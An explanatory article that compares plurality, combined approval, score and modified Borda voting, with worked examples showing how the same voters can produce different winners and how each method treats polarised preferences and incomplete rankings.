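# Do Voting Methods Agree? Majority, Approval, Score and Borda Voting on Polarised Preferences

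## How do the four voting methods work?

A voting method turns the opinions of a group's members into one decision. Committees use voting methods to hire people, societies to elect officers, and countries to choose presidents. With only two options, the one that more than half of the voters support wins, and this method is rarely controversial. With three or more, several reasonable methods can produce different winners from the same voters. Much of social choice theory, the field that studies these methods, descends from an 18th-century dispute between Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet over which option best represents a divided group.

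The four methods make a useful comparison because they range from choosing one option to ranking them all. Under plurality, each voter names one option. Under combined approval voting (CAV), each voter approves, disapproves or stays neutral on every option. In score voting, voters rate each option on a numerical scale, and in the modified Borda count (MBC), they rank the options.

### Ballots and counting rules

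Every voting method has a ballot format, which is what voters write down, and an aggregation rule, which turns a set of ballots into a result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* defines a voting method as a function that assigns a group decision to every possible collection of ballots. That decision can be a winner, a set of tied winners, or a collective ranking of all the options from best to worst. In all four methods here, the counter adds up a total for each option and ranks the options by total. The option with the highest total wins.

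The preference profile is the full list of all voters' preferences over the options. No ballot captures all of it. Voters may also fill in their ballots tactically to influence the result, which makes the ballots a poor guide to the profile even when the format lets voters express their preferences in detail.

The two parts can vary separately. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, five voters grade three options from 0 to 4. Option A gets 4, 4, 2, 2 and 1; B gets 3, 3, 0, 3 and 0; and C gets 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2. If the highest average wins, A wins with 2.6, against 2.4 for C and 1.8 for B. If the highest median wins, B wins with 3, against 2 for each of the others. If the options are compared in pairs, C wins, because three of the five voters grade it above both A and B.

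In its 2026 search for a new secretary-general, the United Nations Security Council used what is in effect a CAV ballot but counted it differently. After the first straw poll the Council's president told reporters, according to a United Nations transcript, that members could mark "encouraged", "discouraged" or no opinion. A candidate needs at least nine votes in favour and no veto from any of the five permanent members, as Xinhua reported in *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). Leaked results of that poll gave Rebeca Grynspan, a former vice president of Costa Rica, 11 positive and four negative votes, which would be a CAV total of 7. But two of the negative votes came from permanent members, and a veto from either would block her whatever the total. In early December the Council still had not agreed on a successor, according to ABC News' *UN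 still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026).

### One voter, four ballots

Suppose a town must choose whether to turn an empty building into a library, a clinic, a gym or a car park. One resident, Maria, wants the library most and the clinic almost as much, has no strong view on the gym, and opposes the car park. The table shows how many points Maria would give each option under each method.

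| Method | Library | Clinic | Gym | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CAV | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Score voting (0 to 4) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| MBC, all four ranked | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| MBC, only two ranked | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

One rough measure of how much a voter can express is the number of different ballots available. Brams and Fishburn (1978) point out in *Approval Voting* that a plurality voter with m options has m + 1 choices, counting abstention, so Maria has five. Counted the same way, she has 81 possible ballots under CAV (three possible marks for each of four options), 625 under score voting, and 65 under the MBC if voters may stop ranking wherever they like. These numbers do not strictly rank the methods by how informative they are, because a ranking and a set of marks record different things.

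### Plurality

Each voter names one option, and an option's total is simply the number of voters who name it:

P(x) = number of voters who name x

The ballot records only a voter's first choice, so Maria's vote for the library is identical to that of a neighbour who also wants the library but detests the clinic.

People often call this "majority voting". The name is accurate with two options because, barring a tie, the winner has more than half the votes. It is misleading with three or more, because an option can win even if most voters wanted something else. With four options, just over a quarter of the votes can be enough. A true majority rule requires more than half the votes, so it would often produce no winner.

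Two elections in New York State show how small the winning share can be. In the 1970 race for the US Senate, the Conservative candidate, James Buckley, won with 39 percent, while two more liberal candidates split the other 61 percent. Brams and Fishburn judged that a majority almost surely preferred either of them to Buckley. A year later, the Democratic nominee for mayor of Ithaca won with 29.1 percent, just ahead of a Republican with 28.9. In an article also called *Approval Voting*, Weber recalls that he supported losing candidates in both races as a graduate student and proposed a new method in response.

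### Combined approval voting

In approval voting, which Weber proposed, each voter votes for as many options as they approve of, and the option with the most approvals wins. Brams and Fishburn developed the theory of this method, and Brams became its leading advocate. The ballot does not show whether a voter who does not approve of an option dislikes it, is indifferent to it, or knows nothing about it.

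CAV separates dislike from the rest. Felsenthal (1989), in *On combining approval with disapproval voting*, compared ordinary approval voting with a version in which the voter can vote for each option, vote against it, or abstain. The total is the net vote:

CAV(x) = number of approvals of x − number of disapprovals of x

Felsenthal concluded that a voter who might decide the result would never choose to abstain on an option, which would make the neutral mark useless, and that the two methods would elect the same winner if everyone used their best strategy. But Alcantud and Laruelle (2016), in *Dis&approval voting*, cite a field experiment during a French presidential election in which people did abstain on candidates when they had the option. They suggest that some people would rather abstain than express a random or false opinion.

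The subtraction embodies a particular judgement, which is that one disapproval cancels exactly one approval. Alcantud and Laruelle prove that CAV is the only rule for such ballots that meets three conditions:

- If every option has as many approvals as disapprovals, all of them tie.
- If there is a single voter, the options that this voter approves win. If there are none, the neutral options win, and if the voter disapproves of everything, all options tie.
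- If two separate groups have some winners in common, those common winners are exactly the winners when the groups vote together.

Other rules are possible without the first condition. Suppose six voters face two options. One voter approves of the first option and five are neutral. Three voters approve of the second option and three disapprove. Under CAV the totals are 1 and 0, so the first option wins. If an approval counted double, the totals would be 2 and 3, and the more divisive option would win on the same ballots.

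CAV discards differences between options at the same level, so Maria's preference for the library over the clinic is lost because both get +1. A blank counts as 0, the middle mark, so an option is not penalised when a voter has never heard of it. Replacing the marks −1, 0 and +1 with 0, 1 and 2 makes no difference to the arithmetic, but Alcantud and Laruelle note evidence that voters give the lowest mark less often when it is negative.

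Few public elections let voters explicitly vote against candidates. In 1987, the Soviet Union introduced a rule for electing deputies under which voters crossed off the names they opposed, and some Chinese village elections have used the same rule. Voters can only cross off a name or leave it, so leaving it may mean approval or indifference.

### Score voting

Each voter rates every option on a fixed scale, here from 0 to 4, and the counter adds the ratings:

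S(x) = s₁(x) + s₂(x) + … + sₙ(x)

where sᵢ(x) is the rating that voter i gives to option x and n is the number of voters. Some definitions use the average instead of the sum, which makes no difference if every voter rates every option. Score voting also goes by the name range voting. Approval voting is the version with two levels and CAV the version with three, so these methods differ in how finely voters can grade and share a rule for adding up.

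The score ballot records more of Maria's opinion than the other three. It shows that she rates the clinic just below the library and the car park far below the gym. It can't record differences smaller than one step of the scale, so a voter who gives two options a 4 can't show which is better. It also can't record ratings beyond the ends of the scale, or what a voter means by a 3. If the counter reads a blank as 0, an unfamiliar option left blank gets the lowest possible rating, whereas under CAV 0 is the middle rating.

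### The modified Borda count

In 1770 Borda objected to the general belief that the candidate with the most votes shows the will of the electors. He argued that this was true with two candidates but could fail with more, because several similar candidates might split a majority's votes. He proposed "election by order of merit", in which each voter ranks the candidates and a candidate earns one point from each ballot for every candidate ranked below it. With four candidates, first place is worth 3 points, second 2, third 1 and last 0.

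A scoring rule gives a fixed number of points for each rank and adds up each candidate's points. The Borda count is a scoring rule, and so is plurality, which gives 1 point for first place and 0 for every other rank.

The modified version concerns voters who rank only some of the options. A voter who ranks k options gives k points to the first, k − 1 to the second, and so on down to 1. Options that the voter leaves out get 0. In symbols, if voter i ranks kᵢ options and puts x in position rᵢ(x), then

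MBC(x) = the sum of kᵢ − rᵢ(x) + 1 over all voters who rank x

If every voter ranks every option, each option gets one more point per voter than under Borda's 3-2-1-0 count, so the collective ranking is the same. The two counts can produce different rankings when voters leave options unranked, because Maria's first choice gets 4 points if she ranks all the options but only 2 if she stops after the clinic.

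Peter Emerson, who promotes the MBC under the name "consensus voting", used it in an online vote on how Britain should fund its political parties. In *The de Borda Experiment*, he reports that 34 of 60 members of the public ranked all nine options. With 59 valid votes, an option could score the maximum of 9 × 59 = 531 points only if everyone ranked all nine options and put it first. The winning option got 272 points, or 51 percent of the maximum. When one participant mistakenly wrote two 3s and no 5, the software counted only that person's first and second preferences, which are worth 2 points and 1 point under the MBC.

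Electowiki's *Borda count* traces the basic idea to Nicholas Cusanus in 1433 and credits Borda with the modified form. The French Academy of Sciences elected members by Borda's method from 1784. Slovenia has used a Borda count to fill two ethnic-minority seats in its National Assembly, and Kiribati and Nauru have used modified forms, according to Wikipedia. Similar points systems decide baseball's Most Valuable Player award and the Heisman Trophy in American college football, according to Symbolab.

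### Order and strength

Rankings are ordinal ballots, which give the order of the options but not the distances between them. Score ballots are cardinal, because the gap between two ratings is meant to show how strong the preference is. CAV is a cardinal ballot with only three levels. Plurality is the least informative ordinal ballot, because it identifies only the voter's first choice.

A score ballot can be converted into a ranking, with ties where the ratings are equal, but a ranking cannot be converted back into scores. One participant in Emerson's vote wrote a 1 for a first choice, a 2 for every option that was "ok" and a 9 for every option the participant opposed. Those marks would have made sense as ratings, but the ballot required a strict order, so the program could use only the 1.

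Cardinal ballots have their own problem, because adding scores assumes that voters use the scale comparably. Suppose one voter rates the gym 4 and the clinic 0, while two others rate the clinic 3 and the gym 2. The gym wins by 8 points to 6, although two of the three voters prefer the clinic. That result may be defensible if the first voter cares four times as much, though whether strength of preference should count at all is a separate question. But the other two may just be cautious and avoid the ends of the scale. If they had scored the same preference as 4 and 0, the clinic would have won by 8 points to 4. We can't tell from the ballots which explanation is right.

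The Borda count handles the problem with a fixed rule that makes each step in a full ranking worth one point for every voter, however strongly or weakly they prefer one option to the next.

### Condorcet winners and losers

Condorcet's approach was to compare the options two at a time. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in head-to-head majority comparisons. A Condorcet loser loses all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with 21 voters and three options:

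| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 7 | A | C | B |
| 7 | B | C | A |
| 6 | C | B | A |

A has 8 first places, B has 7 and C has 6, so A wins under plurality. In pairwise votes, B beats A, C beats A and C beats B, each by 13 to 8. C is therefore the Condorcet winner and A the Condorcet loser, and the majority ranking is the exact reverse of the plurality ranking. Borda's method gives 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third, so C scores 26, B 21 and A 16, which matches the majority ranking here. But Condorcet showed that Borda's method can fail to choose an option that beats all the others in pairwise votes.

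Plurality ballots do not contain enough information to identify a Condorcet winner, whereas full rankings do. However, a Condorcet winner may not exist. If one voter ranks the options A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

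## How can one electorate produce four different winners?

With four options, each of the four methods can elect a different one, even if nobody votes tactically or changes their mind between ballots. Suppose 100 voters rate options A, M, C and B from 0 to 4. The ratings are invented to make every method pick a different winner, so they don't show how often this happens.

| Voters | A | M | C | B |
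|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 24 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Every voter uses these ratings as their score ballot and fills in the other three ballots from them. For CAV, they approve of options they rate 3 or 4, stay neutral on those they rate 2, and disapprove of those they rate 0 or 1. For the MBC, they rank every option they rate above 0 and leave out the rest.

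| Voters | Plurality | Approve | Neutral | Disapprove | MBC ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | A | A, M | C | B | A, M, C |
| 24 | M | A, M | C | B | M, A, C |
| 40 | B | B | C | A, M | B, C |
| 5 | B | B, C | M | A | B, C, M |

A's total under the MBC, for example, is 3 points from each of 31 voters and 2 from each of 24, or 93 + 48 = 141. The full results are:

| Method | A | M | C | B | Collective ranking |
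|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 31 | 24 | 0 | 45 | B, A, M, C |
| CAV | 10 | 15 | 5 | −10 | M, A, C, B |
| Score voting | 196 | 199 | 205 | 180 | C, M, A, B |
| MBC | 141 | 139 | 105 | 95 | A, M, C, B |

B wins under plurality and comes last under the other three methods. C doesn't get a single plurality vote but wins under score voting.

### Why each option wins

B wins under plurality because its opponents split their votes. More than half of the voters, 55, rate B at 0, but 31 of them vote for A and 24 for M. The ballots do not show that all 55 would be happy with either A or M.

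CAV ballots do show this, but scores of 3 and 4 both become +1, so the ballots no longer show who prefers A to M. A and M get 55 approvals each. Five of B's supporters break the tie because they are neutral on M but disapprove of A. M therefore has 40 disapprovals to A's 45, and wins by a net score of 15 to 10.

Score voting elects C because it counts a 3 as less than a 4. To compare it with CAV, we can subtract the middle rating, 2, from every rating. The totals become −4 for A, −1 for M, 5 for C and −20 for B, so C is ahead. Doubling the CAV marks gives the same adjusted ratings, except that each original 3 is treated as a 4. This adds 31 points to M, 24 to A, 5 to C and none to B, which gives M 30, A 20, C 10 and B −20, twice the CAV totals. C does well because 95 voters rate it 2, but that is enough to win only if the 3s given to A and M count for less than 4s.

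Under the MBC, C gets 1 point from each of 95 voters, because it is the lowest option they rank. A and M are close. The 31 voters put A one point ahead of M, while the 24 put M one point ahead of A. The five voters who rank M third and leave out A also put M one point ahead, so A wins by 31 − 29 = 2 points. Under score voting, those five voters rate M two steps above A, which doubles their effect, so M finishes 3 points ahead of A.

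In head-to-head comparisons, A beats M by 31 to 29, with 40 voters indifferent, and beats both C and B by 55 to 45. A is therefore the Condorcet winner. B is the Condorcet loser, because it loses to each of the others by 55 to 45. M beats C by the same margin, so the majority ranking is A, M, C, B, which is also the MBC ranking. But A's majority over M is fairly weak, since only 31 of the 60 voters with a preference between them prefer A.

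### Where voters draw the line

The rule for turning ratings into approvals matters as much as the choice of method. Suppose the same 100 people use ordinary approval voting, with no disapprovals. The winner depends on how high an option must score before voters approve of it:

| Voters approve of | A | M | C | B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 4s | 31 | 24 | 0 | 45 | B wins |
| 3s and 4s | 55 | 55 | 5 | 45 | A and M tie |
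| 2s, 3s and 4s | 55 | 60 | 100 | 45 | C wins |

Voters can set different thresholds for approval. If the 31 approve only of A while the 24 approve of both M and A, A wins outright with 55. If the 24 approve only of M while the 31 approve of both, M wins with 55. Any of the four options can therefore win without anyone misstating their preferences.

CAV requires two cutoffs, one between approval and neutrality and one between neutrality and disapproval. If voters approve only of 4s and stay neutral on 2s and 3s, the totals are −14 for A, −16 for M, 0 for C and −10 for B. C receives no approvals but wins because nobody disapproves of it.

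Brams and Sanver (2005), in *Critical Strategies Under Approval Voting*, give a simple test for whether an option can win an approval vote when everyone votes sincerely, meaning that a voter who approves of one option also approves of every option they like better. The test uses the sincere ballots most favourable to the option being tested. Voters who rank it last approve only of their favourite, and everyone else approves of it and of everything they prefer to it. If the option still loses, no sincere ballots can elect it. They prove that a Condorcet winner always passes this test, but a Condorcet loser sometimes passes too, as B does here.

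People disagree about whether this flexibility is a flaw. Saari and Van Newenhizen (1985), in *The Case Against Bullet, Approval and Plurality Voting*, give an example with 15 voters. Six rank the candidates A, C, B, five rank them B, C, A, and four rank them C, B, A. Each voter approves of their top one or two candidates. A always gets 6 approvals, but B can get anything from 5 to 9 and C anything from 4 to 15, so any of them can win. Saari and Van Newenhizen say that every ranking is possible in this example. A, C, B is not, because C would need more than B's minimum of 5 approvals and fewer than A's 6, but it becomes possible if each group is doubled. They prove that such examples exist for any number of candidates above two, and conclude that approval voting is too indecisive to be a good replacement for plurality.

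Defenders of approval voting accept the mathematical result but reject the conclusion drawn from it. In *The responsiveness of approval voting*, Brams, Fishburn and Merrill (1988) reply that letting voters choose how many candidates to approve allows the result to reflect strength of preference. Brams and Sanver go further, arguing that judgements about which candidates are acceptable should take precedence over electing a Condorcet or Borda winner. A ranking doesn't show whether a voter accepts only their first choice or everyone except their last.

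This is a good defence if the cut-off reflects a real judgement. In the 100-voter example, the ratings stay the same while the winner changes from B to C, so the change can't come from anyone liking C more. It could come from a different view of what is good enough, which the ratings alone do not show, or from something arbitrary, such as the order of the options.

Fioravanti and Terzopoulou (2026), in *Anchor-proofness in Voting*, model voters who see the options one at a time and approve of an option only if it is acceptable and they have not already seen a better one. Suppose our 100 voters find anything they rate 2 or higher acceptable. C wins with all 100 approvals if it comes first, but gets none if it comes last, because every voter has already seen their favourite. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou prove that no approval-based rule is immune to this effect unless it ignores the ballots entirely.

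Real voters are unlikely to follow the model so strictly, but the paper cites Radbruch and Schiprowski, who found that evaluators judge a candidate less favourably when the other candidates they see are better.

### What an incomplete ranking is worth

Rankings have a similar problem because voters may choose how many options to rank. *The problem of indeterminacy in approval, multiple, and truncated voting systems* (Saari and Newenhizen, 1988) extends its criticism of approval voting to systems that accept incomplete rankings. The organisers also have to decide how many points to award for an incomplete ranking.

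Incomplete rankings are common. In the Dublin North constituency at Ireland's 1992 general election, voters could rank up to 12 candidates, but the median voter ranked four and only 8.3 percent ranked them all, according to Narodytska and Walsh (2014), in *The Computational Impact of Partial Votes on Strategic Voting*. They describe three ways to adapt the Borda count. In our example, the 40 voters who rank B first and C second could have their ballots scored as follows:

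- **Fixed points:** B gets 3 points and C gets 2, as they would on a full ballot. A and M get 0.
- **MBC:** B gets 2 points, C gets 1, and A and M get 0.
- **Averaging:** B gets 3 points and C gets 2. Third and fourth place on a full ballot are worth 1 point and 0, so A and M share the remaining point and get half each.

The other 60 voters leave out only one option, which would get 0 points in last place anyway, so their ballots count the same under all three rules. But the 40 voters' ballots are enough to change the winner. Under fixed points, C wins with 145 points, ahead of A with 141, M with 139 and B with 135. Under averaging, A wins with 161, ahead of M with 159, C with 145 and B with 135.

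Even three voters can produce this kind of disagreement. In an example from *The Borda Class*, by Terzopoulou and Endriss, one voter ranks W first and X second, another ranks only X, and a third ranks all four options in the order Y, Z, W, X. Fixed points elect X, while averaging produces a tie between W and X. A third rule, known as "optimistic" Borda in the paper, gives every unranked option the points for the next place down and produces a tie between W and Y. This rule always gives the same ranking as the MBC, because on any one ballot the two rules' scores differ by the same amount for every option.

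The choice also mattered in a 2022 election for a school director in Oakland, California. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (McCune, 2023) recounts the ballots under several methods. With fixed points, Nick Resnick beats Mike Hutchinson by 24,517 points to 23,743. With the optimistic rule, and therefore also with the MBC, Hutchinson wins by 29,329 to 28,690. Resnick had more supporters who ranked nobody else, 3,740 to Hutchinson's 2,327, and fixed points give those ballots more weight. The result is so close that including the write-in candidates, who had only 269 first choices between them, makes Hutchinson the winner under both rules.

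### Emerson's argument for the MBC

*An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (Fox and Bruyns, 2025) reports that Emerson objects to fixed points because they reward "bullet voting", which means ranking only one option. A voter's first choice gets full points even if the voter ranks nothing else, so ranking other options only helps its rivals.

The 31 voters who prefer A can take advantage of this. If they rank A, M and C, C wins under fixed points. If they rank only A and everyone else votes as before, C loses 31 points and A wins. The table shows the result under each rule.

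| Rule | The 31 rank | A | M | C | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed points | A, M, C | 141 | 139 | 145 | 135 | C |
| Fixed points | Only A | 141 | 77 | 114 | 135 | A |
| MBC | A, M, C | 141 | 139 | 105 | 95 | A |
| MBC | Only A | 79 | 77 | 74 | 95 | B |
| Averaging | A, M, C | 161 | 159 | 145 | 135 | A |
| Averaging | Only A | 161 | 128 | 145 | 166 | B |

Under fixed points, the 31 voters gain by hiding their other preferences. Other voters have the same incentive, and if everyone ranked only their favourite, the totals would be 93 for A, 72 for M, 0 for C and 135 for B. These are three times the plurality totals, so Borda's method would give the same result as plurality, which he designed it to replace.

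Under the MBC, the same tactic backfires and elects B, which the 31 like least. A voter who ranks A, M and C puts A one point ahead of M, two ahead of C and three ahead of B, whereas a voter who ranks only A puts it just one point ahead of each. Stopping early can therefore never increase the first choice's lead over any other option. Under fixed points, ranking only A puts it three points ahead of every other option, which increases its lead over M and C and leaves its lead over B unchanged.

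Averaging is in between. Ranking only A puts it two points ahead of each rival. Compared with a full ranking, this is a larger lead over M, the same lead over C and a smaller lead over B. The tactic fails here because B is A's main rival, but it could work against a strong second choice.

Borda's method seems to have had this problem early on. Narodytska and Walsh cite an account in which the French Academy abandoned it partly because members had learned to manipulate it by shortening their lists. They also show that fixed points make manipulation much easier to work out. With full rankings, determining whether two voters can swing a Borda election is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. With fixed points and incomplete rankings, the two voters' best tactic is to vote only for the candidate they want. Under the MBC, the problem remains NP-hard.

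The MBC is still vulnerable to tactical voting in a small or close election. In our example, A leads M by two points. If two of M's 24 supporters ranked M, C and B and left out A, each would take 2 points from A, and M would win by 139 to 137. McLean, in *Majority voting can be a catalyst for populism*, agrees with Emerson that the MBC handles incomplete rankings better than fixed points do, but considers the ease of this second tactic an overwhelming objection to Borda methods in general.

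The rules differ less when voters rank nearly every option. In Emerson's vote on party funding, an ordinary Borda count and the MBC gave the same ranking except that the fourth and fifth options swapped places. He attributes this to the many full or nearly full ballots. The Irish Green Party uses the MBC to elect its chair, according to Narodytska and Walsh. Research still uses fixed points. In *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026), for instance, a voter who names only one of four candidates gives that candidate 3 points.

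### The cost to voters with one acceptable option

Voters who rank a single option may be doing so sincerely, not tactically. Suppose the 31 find only A acceptable and have no preference among M, C and B. Under the MBC, each of them can give A only 1 point, while each of M's 24 supporters gives M 3 points and most of B's supporters give B 2. To make their first choice count as much as other people's, the 31 would have to rank options they consider equally bad.

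Fox and Bruyns argue that this violates the principle that all voters should count equally. With five candidates and 5 points for first place, a full ballot gives 15 points in total, while a ballot that ranks only three candidates gives 12 under fixed points and 6 under the MBC. They also doubt that people can meaningfully rank every candidate in a large field, and more than a tenth of the American elections they studied had over eight candidates.

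A supporter of the MBC could answer that the smaller weight is deliberate. Emerson wants voters to look for a consensus, and someone who ranks only one option gives no information about possible compromises. But this justifies the smaller weight better for voters who hide their second choices than for voters who don't have any.

Pressing people to rank everything can also add noise. The 40 voters who rate both A and M at 0 have no preference between them, but they might put M third and A fourth just because M came first on the ballot paper. M would then win the MBC with 219 points, while A would fall to third with 181. Emerson noticed that some participants in the party-funding vote filled in their lower preferences by going straight down the page, and recommended listing the options in random order.

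Fox and Bruyns prefer averaging, which gives out the same number of points on every ballot. It also preserves the connection between Borda's original count and pairwise comparisons, which the MBC breaks, as McLean points out. Terzopoulou and Endriss show that averaging is equivalent to counting an option's pairwise wins minus its losses. In our original example, A's margins are 2 over M, 10 over C and 10 over B, which add up to 22. A's score of 161 is 11 points above the average of 150, which is half of that total.

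Because of this connection, averaging can never elect a Condorcet loser, but the MBC can, as Fox and Bruyns show with an example of 14 voters. Four voters rank A first, two of them with B second and two with C second. Five rank only B, and five rank only C. B and C each beat A by five votes to four, but A wins under the MBC with 12 points to 11 for each of the others, because A's supporters ranked all three candidates.

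Averaging still puts voters with only one acceptable option at a disadvantage. In the 2022 race for Alaska's House District 6, Sarah Vance was the first choice of 52 percent of voters, and 3,907 of her 4,960 supporters ranked nobody else, compared with only 1,708 of the 4,208 who put Louis Flora first. Fox and Bruyns found that fixed points would elect Vance, but the MBC and averaging would elect Flora. Based on the ballot counts they give, Flora would beat Vance by 1,192 points under the MBC and 92.5 under averaging. They found few reversals like this. Vance's supporters also had little reason to rank anyone else, because they were voting under instant-runoff rules, which use a voter's next choice only after the candidates ranked above it are eliminated.

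## Why do the methods disagree when preferences are polarised?

The four methods can disagree even when there are only two options. Suppose 55 voters rate X at 3 and Y at 2, while 45 rate X at 0 and Y at 4, and everyone turns their ratings into ballots as in the 100-voter example.

| Method | X | Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 55 | 45 | X |
| MBC | 110 | 100 | X |
| CAV | 10 | 45 | Y |
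| Score voting | 165 | 290 | Y |

With two options, plurality and the MBC both count only how many voters prefer each one. An MBC voter puts their favourite exactly one point ahead whether they rank both options or only one, so the MBC always agrees with plurality. Score voting also counts how strongly voters prefer an option. The 55 voters each prefer X by one point and the 45 each prefer Y by four, so Y finishes 180 − 55 = 125 points ahead. Under CAV, a difference in strength matters only when it crosses one of the cut-offs. If the 55 gave Y a score of 1 instead of 2, they would disapprove of it. X would then win under CAV by 10 to −10, although Y would still win under score voting by 235 to 165.

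The methods disagree because of how strongly the 45 oppose X, not because of the 55–45 split alone. If the 45 rated X 3 instead of 0, they would still prefer Y, but X would win under all four methods.

Voters can't show strong opposition when they rank only two options, but when they rank three, they can indicate it to some extent by putting the third option between the other two. How much this affects the result depends on how many points the method gives for second place.

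### A model of a polarised electorate

In *Election methods and political polarization*, Barbaro (2025) models an election with three candidates and three groups of voters. The "supporters" all rank candidate A first, and the "despisers" all rank A last. The third group, the moderates, share a ranking that neither other group holds. Supporters and despisers each outnumber the moderates, but neither group is half the electorate, so any two groups together form a majority.

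Supporters have two possible rankings, despisers have two and moderates have four, which makes 16 combinations. Half are copies of the other half with B and C swapped, so eight remain. In all eight, the despisers rank B first, C second and A last.

In this model, a candidate is polarising if the supporters rank them first and the despisers rank them last, or the other way round. A is always polarising, and B is too when the supporters rank B last. A consensus candidate is one no voter ranks last. The table gives the winner under plurality, the Condorcet method (which elects the Condorcet winner, or nobody if there isn't one) and the Borda count. Where it gives two names, the winner depends on the sizes of the groups.

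| Profile | Supporters | Moderates | Polarising | Consensus | Plurality | Condorcet | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | B, A, C | A | B | B | B | B |
| 2 | A, B, C | A, C, B | A | None | A | A | A or B |
| 3 | A, C, B | B, A, C | A and B | None | B | B | A or B |
| 4 | A, C, B | A, B, C | A and B | None | A | A | A or B |
| 5 | A, B, C | C, A, B | A | None | A or B | None | A or B |
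| 6 | A, B, C | C, B, A | A | B | A or B | B | B |
| 7 | A, C, B | C, A, B | A and B | C | A or B | C | C |
| 8 | A, C, B | C, B, A | A and B | C | A or B | C | C |

Barbaro describes these profiles with two measures from Gehrlein's *Probabilities of election outcomes with two parameters* (2005). The first, k, is the smallest number of last-place rankings that any of the three candidates receives, and the second, r, is the smallest number of middle-place rankings. If k is close to zero, there is a candidate whom hardly anyone ranks last, and if r is close to zero, there is a candidate whom nearly everyone ranks either first or last.

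Both measures are zero in profiles 6, 7 and 8, where the same electorate contains a candidate who divides it completely and another whom nobody ranks last. The measures are therefore not opposite ends of one scale. Gehrlein found that they also differ considerably in how they affect the chance that a Condorcet winner exists. Gehrlein and Lepelley (2010), in *The impact of group coherence on the likelihood of voting paradoxes*, explain that preferences are single-peaked when k is zero. This means the candidates can be placed in a line, with the one nobody ranks last in the middle, so that every voter likes them less and less moving away from their favourite in either direction.

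### When each method elects a polarising candidate

By Barbaro's first theorem, if the Borda count elects a polarising candidate, then plurality also elects one, and the Condorcet winner, if there is one, is polarising too. Neither implication holds in reverse.

Profiles 1, 6, 7 and 8 have a consensus candidate, who always wins under the Borda count. In profile 8, this candidate is C. Despisers and moderates prefer C to A, while supporters and moderates prefer C to B. Any two groups form a majority, so C is the Condorcet winner. C also wins the Borda count, because the majority who prefer C to a rival rank C at least one place ahead, while the other voters rank C second, only one place behind. Plurality, however, never elects C in profiles 7 and 8, because only the smallest group ranks C first.

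In profiles 2, 3 and 4, more than half the voters rank the same polarising candidate first. Plurality and the Condorcet method both elect that candidate, so the Borda count can't elect a worse one. It can elect a better one, B, only in profile 2.

Profile 5 has a majority cycle. The Borda count elects A there only if the despisers are less than a third of the electorate. The supporters must then be the largest group, so plurality also elects A. With more despisers, the two methods can differ. Suppose 48 percent rank A, B, C, 40 percent rank B, C, A and 12 percent rank C, A, B. Plurality elects A, but the Borda count elects B. Head to head, A beats B by 60 to 40, B beats C by 88 to 12, and C beats A by 52 to 48. Many methods that follow Condorcet's approach resolve such a cycle by ignoring the narrowest majority, which here is C's over A, so A wins. Barbaro proves that methods of this kind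 always elect the plurality winner in profile 5.

The theorem concerns only whether the winner is polarising, so two methods can still elect different polarising candidates. *Electoral Methods and Political Polarization* (Barbaro, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, gives an example with the rankings of profile 3, where 48 percent of voters rank A, C, B, 32 percent rank B, C, A and 20 percent rank B, A, C. Plurality elects B with 52 percent. The Borda count elects A, even though nearly a third of voters rank A last.

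Barbaro's main concern is how results like these affect the way candidates campaign, which a four-candidate example illustrates:

| Share of voters | First election | Second election |
|---|---|---|
| 34% | A, D, C, B | D, A, C, B |
| 33.5% | B, D, C, A | B, C, A, D |
| 32.5% | C, D, B, A | C, B, A, D |

In the first election, everyone ranks D second. D is the Condorcet and Borda winner, but A wins under plurality with 34 percent and D gets no votes. D then adopts a platform that strongly appeals to the first group and alienates everyone else. In the second election, D wins under plurality with 34 percent, even though two-thirds of voters now rank D last. Under the Borda count, the same change would move D from first place to last.

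### How much a second place is worth

With three candidates, every scoring rule is equivalent to giving 1 point for a first place, λ points for a second and 0 for a third, where λ is between 0 and 1. λ is 0 for plurality and ½ for the Borda count. Under anti-plurality, λ is 1, so each voter in effect votes against one candidate. The Dowdall system, which Nauru uses, gives 1, ½ and ⅓ points. Subtracting ⅓ from each and dividing by ⅔ gives 1, ¼ and 0, so λ is ¼.

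Suppose 42 percent of voters rank A > C > B, 40 percent rank B > C > A and 18 percent rank C > B > A. This is an example of profile 8, in which A and B are polarising and C is the consensus candidate. For every 100 voters, the totals are 42 for A, 40 + 18λ for B and 18 + 82λ for C.

| Rule | λ | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0 | 42 | 40 | 18 | A |
| Dowdall | 0.25 | 42 | 44.5 | 38.5 | B |
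| Borda | 0.5 | 42 | 49 | 59 | C |
| Anti-plurality | 1 | 42 | 58 | 100 | C |

B overtakes A when λ passes 2/18, or about 0.11, and C overtakes B when λ passes 22/64, or about 0.34. A's total never changes because nobody ranks A second.

Barbaro's second theorem generalises this. If a scoring rule elects a candidate who isn't polarising, then every rule with a higher λ elects the same candidate from the same rankings. Raising λ gives each candidate extra points in proportion to their number of second places. Barbaro checks each profile and finds that the non-polarising candidate with a chance of winning always has more second places than any polarising candidate, so if that candidate is already ahead, raising λ widens the lead.

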